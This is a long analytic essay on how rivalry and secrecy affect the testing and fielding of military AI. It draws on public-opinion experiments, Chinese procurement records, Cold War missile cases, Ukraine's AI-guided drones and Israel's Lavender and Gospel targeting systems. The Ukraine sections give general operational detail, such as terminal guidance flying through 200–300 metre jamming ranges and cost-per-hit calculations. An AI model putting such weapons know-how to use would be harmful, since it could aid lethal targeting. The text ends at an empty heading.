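Researchers have mostly used survey experiments to study how armed forces respond to rivals, because they can't give one defence ministry a secretive rival and another an open one, then compare how long each spends on testing. In these experiments, randomly chosen groups of people get different facts about a weapon or a rival, so differences in their answers probably come from those facts.

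### When people hear that a rival has the weapon

Michael Horowitz published an early experiment on public support for autonomous weapons in 2016. Support was higher among Americans who first read an argument for the weapons, such as that they would protect US troops or work better than other weapons, than among those who simply gave their opinion. Support also rose when people heard that other nations were developing the weapons, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a Colgate Maroon-News article on one of his lectures. He told his audience that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries have the technology. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz claims only that opposition depends on context, and acknowledges that his sample was not representative.

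In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Carpenter (2016), in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments for the weapons. Nobody in his experiment read about a robot that malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz replied that he had left out such cases because the public was already opposed. Among people who had read no argument, 48 per cent were against the weapons and 38 per cent in favour. His choice makes sense in a study of how firm that opposition is, but it means the experiment can't show whether fear of a rival still moves people who have also heard about the dangers, as procurement officials usually have.

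*AI on the Battlefield?* repeated the exercise with 2,500 people in the United States. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when they learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The study concludes that worries about security can override opposition to a taboo weapon. But Americans have little to fear from an ally's weapons, so some people may have become more supportive because a weapon that others build seems normal. News of foreign competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit such weapons, so people can support both developing the weapons and limiting them.

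Two polls found shifts in opinion of about the same size. Brookings, a US think tank, asked adult internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare. Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 about developing AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

| Poll | Support, no rival mentioned | Support if rivals develop them | Opposition, no rival mentioned | Opposition if rivals develop them |
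|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | 30% | 45% | 39% | 25% |
| Gallup | 39% | 53% | 48% | 32% |

Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* describes the Gallup question as being about other nations developing the weapons first. These were polls rather than experiments, and people who answer both questions may notice what the mention of a rival implies.

Both polls also asked about development, which comes well before fielding. ITIF (2026), a US technology think tank, found that only 21 per cent of Americans wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 per cent wanted it to research them without deploying them. Yet 71 per cent agreed that it should develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. A threat from abroad seems to persuade a majority to support development but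 not deployment.

People can also find the argument about rivals convincing and still reject its conclusion. In a survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, 60 to 64 per cent of respondents found arguments against a treaty ban on lethal autonomous weapons convincing, including the argument that enemies could gain an advantage. But the arguments for a ban convinced more people, and 74 per cent supported a ban.

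Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The experiment did not vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons of its own, so it doesn't contradict Horowitz. It suggests that evidence of a weapon's faults can change people's minds if they see it.

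### What officers said, and what nobody has asked

Officers reacted differently from the public. Lushenko's experiment at the US war colleges, described earlier, also varied which other country had adopted the AI system. The country was an adversary (China or Russia), an ally (Turkey or France) or a partner (Israel or Saudi Arabia). Lushenko had predicted that officers would trust the system more if adversaries used it too, but he found no such effect. One officer saw China's adoption as a reason for doubt, because China might also have developed ways to defeat the system.

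This is weak evidence against the idea that rivalry makes officers trust AI too readily. With so few officers, a small effect could have gone undetected. Every scenario also began with a large war against an equal opponent, which may have made the threat so obvious that naming another user added little. Trust also differs from urgency, since an officer may doubt that a system works and still want it next month because the enemy has one.

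None of these studies measures procurement. Members of the public don't set test schedules, and most know little about the subject. The research group GovAI (2019) found that Americans underestimated the AI research of both the United States and China. A government might consider public opinion when it decides whether to build a weapon, but few voters will learn about it if the government shortens the weapon's trial from six months to two.

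A better experiment would give procurement officials and testers a realistic file on a new system, including its test results so far and its remaining trials. Some participants would read that a rival had fielded a similar system, others that the rival had only announced one, and others that nobody knew whether the rival had one. Researchers would then ask each participant how many more months of testing they would require. Differences between the groups' answers would show which kind of news shortens testing. Participants might still behave differently when a real programme and their own careers were at stake.

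### What outsiders can see of China's military AI

American officials can consult secret intelligence on what China has fielded, but the public debate relies heavily on documents that the PLA publishes because it has to tell companies what it wants to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of these documents, requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The requests cover command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, in every domain of war.

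CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined the next step, contract awards, for the same two years. Of the 1,560 organisations that won the awards it examined, 1,222 won only one contract. That could reflect either many small trials or a broad build-up.

| Published document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | Some part of the PLA wanted a system | Whether anyone could supply it |
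| Award notice | The PLA chose a supplier | Whether the product arrived and worked |
| Parade or official film | The hardware exists | What its software can do |
| Article by a Chinese expert | An insider's opinion of the problem | Whether commanders agree, and what has changed since |

These records leave out secret purchases and test results, and they don't show whether a unit now uses a system every day. Repeat orders, training contracts and purchases of spare parts would be better evidence of fielding than the original request, since an army seldom pays to maintain something it has abandoned.

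Readers can therefore find reasons for alarm or calm in the same documents. Someone inclined to alarm can point to the breadth of the requests. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on an analysis of the documents to argue for tighter limits on sales of American chips, as Congress prepared to discuss several related bills. The requests show that the PLA wants advanced US-designed chips, which is a good reason to think the limits matter, but they don't show how much the PLA would achieve with them.

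The claims can also become exaggerated as others repeat them. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarised the researchers' findings by saying that the PLA "is testing" AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets, although an army that asks for bids may not have anything to test yet.

Chinese experts' writing gives some reason for calm. Besides their doubts about data and testing, many of the experts in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* feared that the PLA trailed the US military in developing and fielding AI, though they also saw AI as a chance to catch up or overtake it. Their articles date from 2020 to 2022, and some experts may have warned of a gap to win more funding. Still, the articles suggest that people in both countries have urged their own side to hurry by arguing that the other was ahead.

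America's Replicator initiative fell far short of its target, so a Chinese analyst who took its announcement at face value would have been misled. A request from the PLA deserves as much scepticism. But analysts can also be too sceptical, because secret programmes may be further along than published ones. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* sensibly recommends continuous monitoring of open sources, both to catch early signs of deployment and to keep the challenge in proportion.

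### The missile gap

The missile gap of the late 1950s shows how badly secrecy can distort estimates of a rival. American intelligence had little evidence to check Khrushchev's boasts and the US Air Force's estimates, both described earlier. U-2 spy planes photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Satellites began to return photographs that August, and by September 1961 American analysts had sharply reduced their estimates. The Soviet Union had been using secrecy to hide weakness, which is a common reason for it, but the United States had interpreted the secrecy as a sign of strength.

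The fear encouraged the United States to build more missiles. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large a nuclear arsenal with more accurate information about Soviet plans. But better information did not stop the build-up, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in service. By then it had a missile programme, factories and bases, and the Soviet Union might still catch up.

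The Atlas D, an American intercontinental missile, also provides some evidence of early fielding. Its first three test flights all failed between April and June 1959. The Air Force declared the missile operational that September after several successes. It was unreliable and slow to fuel, and the Air Force had retired all its Atlas missiles by 1965.

But the missile gap can explain only part of this haste. The Air Force had decided in the mid-1950s, before Khrushchev boasted about his factories, to develop the missile, test it and build its bases at the same time. Fear of Soviet missiles also drove that decision, so rivalry probably did speed up fielding. The mistaken estimates of the late 1950s then made it harder to slow down. If the Soviet Union had really been as far ahead as the Air Force believed, an unreliable missile might have been worth having early.

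### Missile defence against North Korea

American national missile defence is a better case for studying testing, because auditors recorded what the government knew when it fielded the system. The system was designed to hit an incoming warhead in space with an interceptor launched from the ground. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea might be able to threaten the United States with a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to build one, perhaps with little warning. The next month North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The third stage failed, but American analysts had not expected the rocket to have one.

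Two presidents then responded differently to much the same threat. In September 2000 Bill Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor, saying he did not yet have enough confidence in the technology. Two of the three attempts to hit a target had failed. In December 2002 George W. Bush ordered the military to begin fielding the system in 2004. By then five of eight attempts had succeeded, although the latest had failed only six days before the announcement. The tests were also easier than a real attack would be, because the interceptors flew on a substitute booster and the targets carried beacons that helped the system track them.

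In April 2004, the GAO warned in *Missile Defense: Actions Are Needed to Enhance Testing and Accountability* that the system's effectiveness would be largely unproven when it went on alert later that year. Crews installed the first interceptor in Alaska that July. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors failed to launch. In July 2006, North Korea first tested the long-range missile that had worried US officials, and it failed within a minute. An interceptor of the type in service did not hit a target until that September.

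In hindsight, hurrying gained very little, but officials in 2002 could not know when North Korea's missile would be ready. They also had a reasonable argument that a defence that sometimes works is better than none. An interceptor that misses leaves a city no worse off than if nobody had fired it, so L was lower for this system than for a targeting tool that may kill the wrong people. Some of the early interceptor sites were also useful for testing.

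The argument is weaker for building many interceptors before finding their faults. A later version of the interceptor failed both its flight tests in 2010, after the military had begun installing it. In 2013 the GAO reported that the estimated cost of testing and repairing that version had risen from $236 million to more than $1.2 billion. A government that overestimates its defences may also take more risks in a crisis. Given what was known in 2002, a small site for trials and emergencies was defensible, but fielding the system as a national defence looks premature.

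North Korea gave the US government a strong reason to hurry, and its secrecy made it hard to tell when the threat would arrive. But Clinton also faced North Korea, and he waited. Bush had promised missile defence in his campaign, and in 2002 his administration withdrew from the treaty that restricted it and exempted the programme from many ordinary purchasing rules. North Korea's conduct explains why both presidents wanted the system, but domestic politics and the test results do more to explain why only Bush ordered it.

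### Nuclear command, where rivals have professed caution

Nuclear command suggests that rivalry and secrecy are not enough to make armed forces field AI hastily. The nuclear powers guard their launch procedures closely, and each has to worry that an opponent might strike before it can respond. Yet in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise on nuclear weapons in 2022.

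Self-interest can explain this caution. In the earlier wartime example, a six-month delay lost 30 and the tests avoided an expected loss of 20, because L was 100. If an error in nuclear command would instead lose 100,000, tests that reduce its chance by 0.1 percentage points avoid an expected loss of 100. That is more than the delay loses, so waiting is better even in war. Much of the harm would fall on the government that made the error, since its opponent would probably fire back. A state with submarines that can survive a first strike also gains less from deciding a few minutes faster.

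The promise covers the decision to use the weapons, but not necessarily the software that detects an attack or summarises it for a president. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that automation bias could do great harm if an algorithm that identifies missile launches has been trained on too little data. A president might keep formal control of the decision while relying on a warning that nobody had properly checked.

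Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check whether it keeps the promise made in Lima. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system to make sure it could retaliate if an American strike killed its leaders. Perimeter kept people in the chain, but it shows that rivalry can push even nuclear command towards automation. The Lima statement is weaker evidence of what the two governments do than of what they were willing to say in public. It is still some evidence of what they do, because a government that wanted to automate launch decisions would have had little reason to volunteer such a statement.

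### Proposals for more openness

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed several confidence-building measures for military AI, including more openness about testing and an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave when they meet those of another country. Their model was the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for encounters at sea. Each captain could see whether the other ship was following those rules. A captain can also see what a drone does, but may be unable to tell whether autonomous software or a human pilot is controlling it.

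The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the Biden administration announced in February 2023, deals more directly with testing. States that endorse it agree to test military AI for its intended uses throughout its life, train the people who use it and have senior officials review the most consequential applications. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It has no inspectors and does not require anyone to publish test results. The February version also called for human control in nuclear decisions, but the version other states endorsed that November left this out.

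Lushenko writes that the declaration reinforces the US directive on autonomous weapons and aligns other states' efforts with it. That can help allies who share equipment, because a common test standard saves them from repeating work. It does much less to reassure a rival that hasn't joined. The Biden administration had only begun to implement the declaration when it left office in January 2025.

Openness might also reassure a government's own forces. The officers in Lushenko's experiment trusted AI more when it was regulated, whether the regulation was international or American. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with American regulation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lushenko wrote for the Modern War Institute that a lack of oversight lowered trust even when officers read that China or Russia was adopting the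 technology. A ministry could therefore gain some of this trust through its own regulators, without waiting for a treaty.

The widest forum for such agreements is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but did not win consensus.

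The members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

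The result gives armed forces no new duty to test or disclose anything before 2028. A future agreement could help by requiring states to publish how they review and test autonomous weapons, even if their capabilities stayed secret. A ban that no one could verify might do little to calm rivals, since each could suspect the other of secretly adding the forbidden software. The conference also made little progress on reporting by members. Procedural disputes prevented it from reviewing how they were carrying out the existing convention, Anews reports.

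Russian objections over procedure also led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the UN, where no single country could block an agreement. Such talks would be easier to conclude, but if Russia, the United States or China stayed out, their rivals would learn little about the weapons they fear most.

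Even a state at war may favour binding rules. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), although its forces were using AI in drones against Russia.

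## Fielding drones with AI in Ukraine's war

War makes delay more harmful, but it can also make failure more harmful. A Ukrainian unit may lose soldiers while it waits for a better drone, but it may also lose them by relying on a faulty one. In the earlier wartime example, delaying six months for testing caused a loss of 30 and avoided a loss of only 20. If the war also doubled the loss from a serious failure, to 200, the same tests would avoid a loss of 40 and be worth the delay.

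Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe both effects in wars that are not between great powers. They argue that shortages and lack of time may push governments to deploy AI hastily. But armed forces also want weapons that behave predictably, so the pressure may have little effect unless safety measures substantially reduce speed or capability. They call this hypothesis "plausible but highly conditional" and decline to put numbers on it, because the numbers would look more precise than the evidence allows. They worry mainly that people might lose control of AI far more capable than anything on Ukraine's drones.

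They also hypothesize that a state in a long war may use AI to do the work of people it no longer has. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and its military wants unmanned systems to replace them in direct combat, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar wrote the March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

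### Faster approval and fewer checks

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. Steckler reports that it can now do so in as little as two weeks. The first large cut in approval time came in September 2022, when the government simplified the rules. In 30 days that autumn, the defence ministry cleared seven Ukrainian drones for service, up from one or two a year previously, according to Militarnyi's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine cleared 7 Ukrainian-made UAVs into operation*. In the first nine months of 2024, Ukraine approved 140 drone designs and 33 ground robots.

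Some of the time saved had previously been wasted. Approval had taken months partly because nobody had fixed the order or timing of the steps, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry announces introduction of simplified procedure for admission to operation*. A product also could not complete its technical evaluation until a state customer confirmed a need for it. The government dropped that condition on 2 March 2026, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a note by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko.

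But Ukraine also removed checks on whether products work. Under the procedure that Interfax-Ukraine describes, officials can admit a drone after joint tests, or after only studying its maker's declared characteristics. The March 2026 reform went further by letting the state buy unmanned systems and battlefield jamming equipment on the maker's own quality certificate, with no additional state oversight. The maker bears full responsibility for quality, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. That may help the state get its money back, but it doesn't protect a soldier whose drone fails during an attack.

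The earlier rule suggests that Ukraine was right to abandon the old process but has less reason to give up the remaining two-week check. With a wartime benefit of 5 a month and a loss of 100 from a serious failure, a year of approval loses 60, so it would have to cut the chance of such a failure by 60 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is hardly possible. A two-week check loses only 2.5, so a cut of 2.5 points is enough. A real trial of a new product could easily achieve that, but reading the maker's claims might not. If the failure of a reconnaissance drone causes a loss of only 10, however, the two-week check must cut the chance by 25 points, and it makes more sense to send the drone straight to a willing unit.

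Sullivan's argument implied that forces at war would skip even short tests that are worth the delay. The certificate rule partly supports that prediction, although Ukraine still has other ways to catch a bad product. Units can buy drones and parts directly, according to UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front*, and the number of Ukrainian drone makers has grown from seven to more than 500. A commander who distrusts one maker's certificate can buy from another, which works well for faults that units notice and tell each other about.

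Ukraine's defence ministry has suspended some of its rules on using drones, but only until three months after martial law ends, according to its *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. An end date makes it harder for a wartime exception to become a peacetime habit. The ministry announced no such limit for the certificate rule.

### Test in Ukraine

Since July 2025 Ukraine has also invited foreign companies to test their products on its battlefield. Brave1, a government-backed organisation that supports defence technology companies, runs the programme, called Test in Ukraine. *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* (Desmarais, 2025) lists drones, jamming equipment and AI among the products the programme accepts. By August about 45 foreign companies had applied, according to *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine* (2025).

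A company registers online, Brave1 decides whether the product is suitable, and the two agree on the conditions of the trial. The company can take part in the trial or hand the product over and wait for a report, according to Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, a guide for Lithuanian firms. If it hands the product over, it teaches Ukrainian soldiers online how to use it. The soldiers then try it in combat and send back their findings, according to a Reuters account relayed in Komersant Ukrainian's *New technologies against Russia* (2025).

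Some trials take place outside combat. The first company to take part, Diehl of Germany, tested an unmanned ground vehicle at a brigade's training ground, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. Ukraine also lets manufacturers use military test ranges for free under the Iron Range programme. Experts write an official report, and the manufacturer can improve the product and apply again.

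If a product fails in combat, the soldiers using it may be killed, while the company may lose a prototype. Brave1 advises companies on what to do with damaged or destroyed equipment, but the government did not say in its announcement who pays for it. Ukraine does benefit, because it learns early which foreign products work well and Brave1 matches companies with Ukrainian manufacturers for joint production. But the companies can also use the results to improve what they sell to other armies, which benefit from tests that put Ukrainian soldiers at risk.

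Testing on a range first would reduce those risks with little delay. In 2024 the American company Shield AI first flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone on a test range against seven powerful jammers operating at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. Ukraine later ordered more than 200 of the company's drones. This account comes from interviews with Shield AI, which had a strong interest in describing a success, but the order of the tests was sensible because a drone that can't survive jammers on a range shouldn't be sent to the front.

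### What the AI does

Most small drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. AI can take over parts of the pilot's job, such as target recognition, in which software finds objects in the video, classifies them and follows them as they move. According to CSIS, developers have extended the software's range from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions.

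Terminal guidance software controls a drone during the last part of its flight. A pilot flies the drone to the area, selects a target, such as a truck, and flips a switch. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Russian forces often protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach only 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from further away can fly through the jamming without its pilot's help.

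A module that does this consists of a small computer, often with a camera, and fits on many kinds of drone. Steckler gives the price of one made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law as $300, while a year earlier CSIS had put it at $50 to $100. The two may be describing different versions. At either price, a military unit can afford to try several and throw away those that work poorly.

Long-range drones use AI to navigate without GPS, which Russia jams along a strip about 60 kilometres wide near the border. An onboard computer compares what the drone's camera sees with stored satellite images and terrain data. Planners may give a drone more than 1,000 waypoints to help it avoid air defences. But people still do much of the work. Operators mostly fly the final approach by hand for the Lyutyi, a drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries.

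Ukraine also tests some of its software before sending it to the front. A defence ministry team called Avengers has built a set of images for comparing target recognition models, and keeps it separate from the images used to train them. The set includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath anti-drone nets. This is close to the independent benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry found missing in the United States, and it shows that a country at war can keep a useful test while dropping slower ones. But the set measures only how well software recognises equipment in pictures. A guidance module also has to work with a particular drone. Fitting one company's kit to a new design takes several weeks to a month of manual adjustment, so a module that works on one drone may need another trial on the next.

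### Where the 70 to 80 per cent comes from

The best-known estimate of this AI's value is that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. CSIS reports that several people from different military organisations and companies in Ukraine agreed that these figures were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, because they know the subject well, but some of them worked for companies in the business. The figures did not come from a trial, and CSIS does not describe any comparison of similar pilots flying similar missions with and without the software.

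The success rate without AI also depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. If the higher figure of 70 to 80 per cent with AI is right, AI makes a typical pilot at least four and a half times as successful, but a very good one only about one and a half to two and a half times. A drone that reaches its target may also fail to destroy it, because the software can usually hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily the weakest part of the tank.

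A unit can decide whether a module is worth buying without an exact figure. If a drone costs $500 and a typical pilot hits with 15 per cent of flights, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. A module that adds $300 lowers the cost per hit if it raises the success rate above 24 per cent, so the purchase makes sense even if the interviewees were far too optimistic. For a skilled pilot who already hits with 40 per cent of flights, the rate must exceed 64 per cent, or 48 per cent if the module costs $100, so the estimate matters much more when deciding whether to give modules to the best pilots.

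Ukraine could measure the effect directly by fitting modules to a random half of the drones on similar missions and recording which drones reached their targets. About 350 flights in each half should be enough to detect even a modest improvement, from 30 to 40 per cent. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler, so a few brigades could collect the data quickly. Commanders might reasonably refuse to withhold a working module from soldiers under attack, but while modules are scarce, most drones will fly without one anyway.

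In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Ukraine had approved such drones quickly but had not immediately used them on a large scale, which limited the harm an undiscovered fault could do.

### What the pilots still do

By August 2025, AI was in use almost everywhere in Ukraine's forces, according to their commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, who added that "you have to take into account that it can make mistakes". A year later, Steckler found that every unmanned system in the war still needed at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that its military did not expect to do without them soon. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law called progress on swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other, "overstated".

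The word "autonomous" can therefore mislead. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people operated by remote control. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* notes that the label is often applied to platforms that rely on pre-programmed automation.

Ukraine's caution about full autonomy and the spread of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable both fit the other half of the theory, that armed forces at war want reliable weapons. The cable carries the pilot's signals, which protects them from radio jamming. Terminal guidance is largely meant to address the same problem, but the cable solves it without AI. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted both FPV and fibre-optic drones because they seemed too primitive, but accepted them when soldiers at the front demanded them.

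Weapons that had passed peacetime tests often did badly. Like the Switchblade, the US company Skydio's X2 reconnaissance drone struggled against jamming. It used fixed radio frequencies because Skydio had designed it around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little or no jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. The failure came from those requirements rather than from haste, and longer testing against them would not have prevented it. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, and the company then supplied a new drone that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

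Much less is known about how Russia decides that a drone is ready. *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, reports that both sides were intensifying their search for a technological breakthrough in early 2025. Steckler reports that Russian drones, like Ukrainian ones, have contained Nvidia processors suited to running AI on board, and that Russia buys these processors through unofficial channels. The processors are evidence that Russia is trying to give its drones more autonomy, but they don't show how long Russia tests the software or how often the drones hit the wrong target.

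Each side's adaptations also make the other's test results outdated. Both use inflatable decoys and camouflage, so Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their recognition software on new footage. A module that worked in March may need another trial in June, even if nobody has changed it.

### The M-16, body armour and when combat is a good test

The M-16 rifle was also tested in combat, in Vietnam, with much worse results for the marines who had to rely on it. The Army had switched to an ammunition powder that left more residue, and many men received neither cleaning kits nor proper instruction. A marine could tell at once that his rifle had jammed but usually couldn't exchange it for another model, whereas a Ukrainian pilot whose guidance module fails can go back to flying by hand. Congress investigated in 1967, and the Army improved the rifle's chamber, its maintenance and the training.

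Combat is a worse test of body armour than of drones, because a soldier can wear a faulty plate for a year without noticing anything wrong. The US Army, which had issued untested armour in the early 2000s, recalled more than 16,000 sets of plates in 2009 after Pentagon auditors questioned how it had tested them, though it maintained that they were safe. Years of war had not shown whether they were, since most plates are never hit by a bullet. Tests on a firing range could have provided much of the answer in a day. If one plate in 20 is faulty, shooting at 60 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad plate.

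| | AI guidance on a small drone | M-16 rifle | Body armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon a fault appears | Usually within one flight | After some use, often in a fight | Perhaps never, until a bullet hits |
| What a failure usually loses | A cheap drone | The user's means of defence | The user's life or health |
| Whether the user can stop using it | Usually, by flying manually or changing supplier | Rarely | Rarely, without going unprotected |
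| Whether the user sees the failure | Often, on video | Yes | Not before it matters |

AI guidance does well on all four counts, so Ukraine had good reason to field it after light testing, especially in small numbers and with a pilot choosing the target. The M-16 did well only on the last count, which was not enough. Soldiers knew what was wrong with the rifle long before the people who could fix it found out.

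But the video shows some failures better than others. Terminal guidance is most useful when jamming cuts the link, and the pilot may then lose the video just before impact. Unless another drone is watching, nobody in the unit will know whether the drone hit its target or drifted onto something beside it. A strike on the wrong person can also look like a success. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that finds targets automatically, recognises infantry, tanks and civilian cars, among other things. Soldiers drive civilian cars near the front, but the software can't identify who is inside. Mistaken strikes like this may therefore go unnoticed, as they can with targeting software.

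Armed forces at peace would also gain less from Ukraine's methods. If they copied its two-week approvals, they would test as lightly as Ukraine does, but without thousands of flights a day against a real enemy to expose the faults.

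## AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

War exposes the faults of drones much more than those of software that recommends targets. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong address may see the building collapse as planned, while the people who could tell him about the mistake are dead or on the enemy's side. Israel has used such software in Gaza, and the United States used it against Iran in 2026. Much of what the public knows about both cases comes from soldiers and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

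### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures for Israel to attack, while Lavender marks people, according to Common Dreams. The Israeli military said in November 2023 that it was using Gospel to produce targets quickly. The Conversation reports that a former intelligence officer, describing how much Gospel produced, called it "a mass assassination factory". No error rate for Gospel is public.

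The claim that AI raised Israel's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day comes from Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023. Sullivan applies it to both systems, but Kochavi was describing the short war of May 2021, and he added that the military had attacked about half of the new targets. The rise, more than 700-fold if taken literally, compares whole years with days of war, when the military would have looked for more targets anyway. Nobody outside the military has checked either number, and neither measures how many targets were correct.

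The fullest account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked man went home, often to his family.

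The officers also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it had marked 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer, quoted by Longreads (2024), described himself and his colleagues as a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

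The Israeli military denied much of this, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It described its systems as tools that help analysts and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Some public evidence suggests that Israel at least wanted a tool like Lavender. In a 2021 book, an author using a pseudonym argued for a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets, and +972 Magazine identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. In February 2023, another officer told a conference at Tel Aviv University that his unit had used machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups based on known ones, though he said people made the decisions. But the claims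 about the error rate and the 20-second checks rest on the testimony of the unnamed officers, which Fortune (2024) could not verify.

### What the 10 per cent leaves out

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. The army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths.

The sample of 300 cases was large enough to be useful, since chance alone would shift the result by only three or four percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the staff had to check Lavender's output against other Israeli intelligence. If both relied on the same mistaken informer, the error would have counted as a correct identification.

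The result also applied only to the scores the staff had sampled. One officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. A larger share of those people were probably civilians, and the officers did not describe a second test.

Checking that a target is a man can catch a case in which a woman is using a wanted man's phone, but not one in which a civilian man has the same name as a militant. A better check would have taken longer, though perhaps not prohibitively so. At half an hour each, checking 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days and could start with the most dangerous people.

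For low-ranking militants, the army would have lost little by waiting a few weeks. A wrong name could do much more harm. The officers said the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so a mistake about one man could kill his whole family.

### Maven and Claude against Iran

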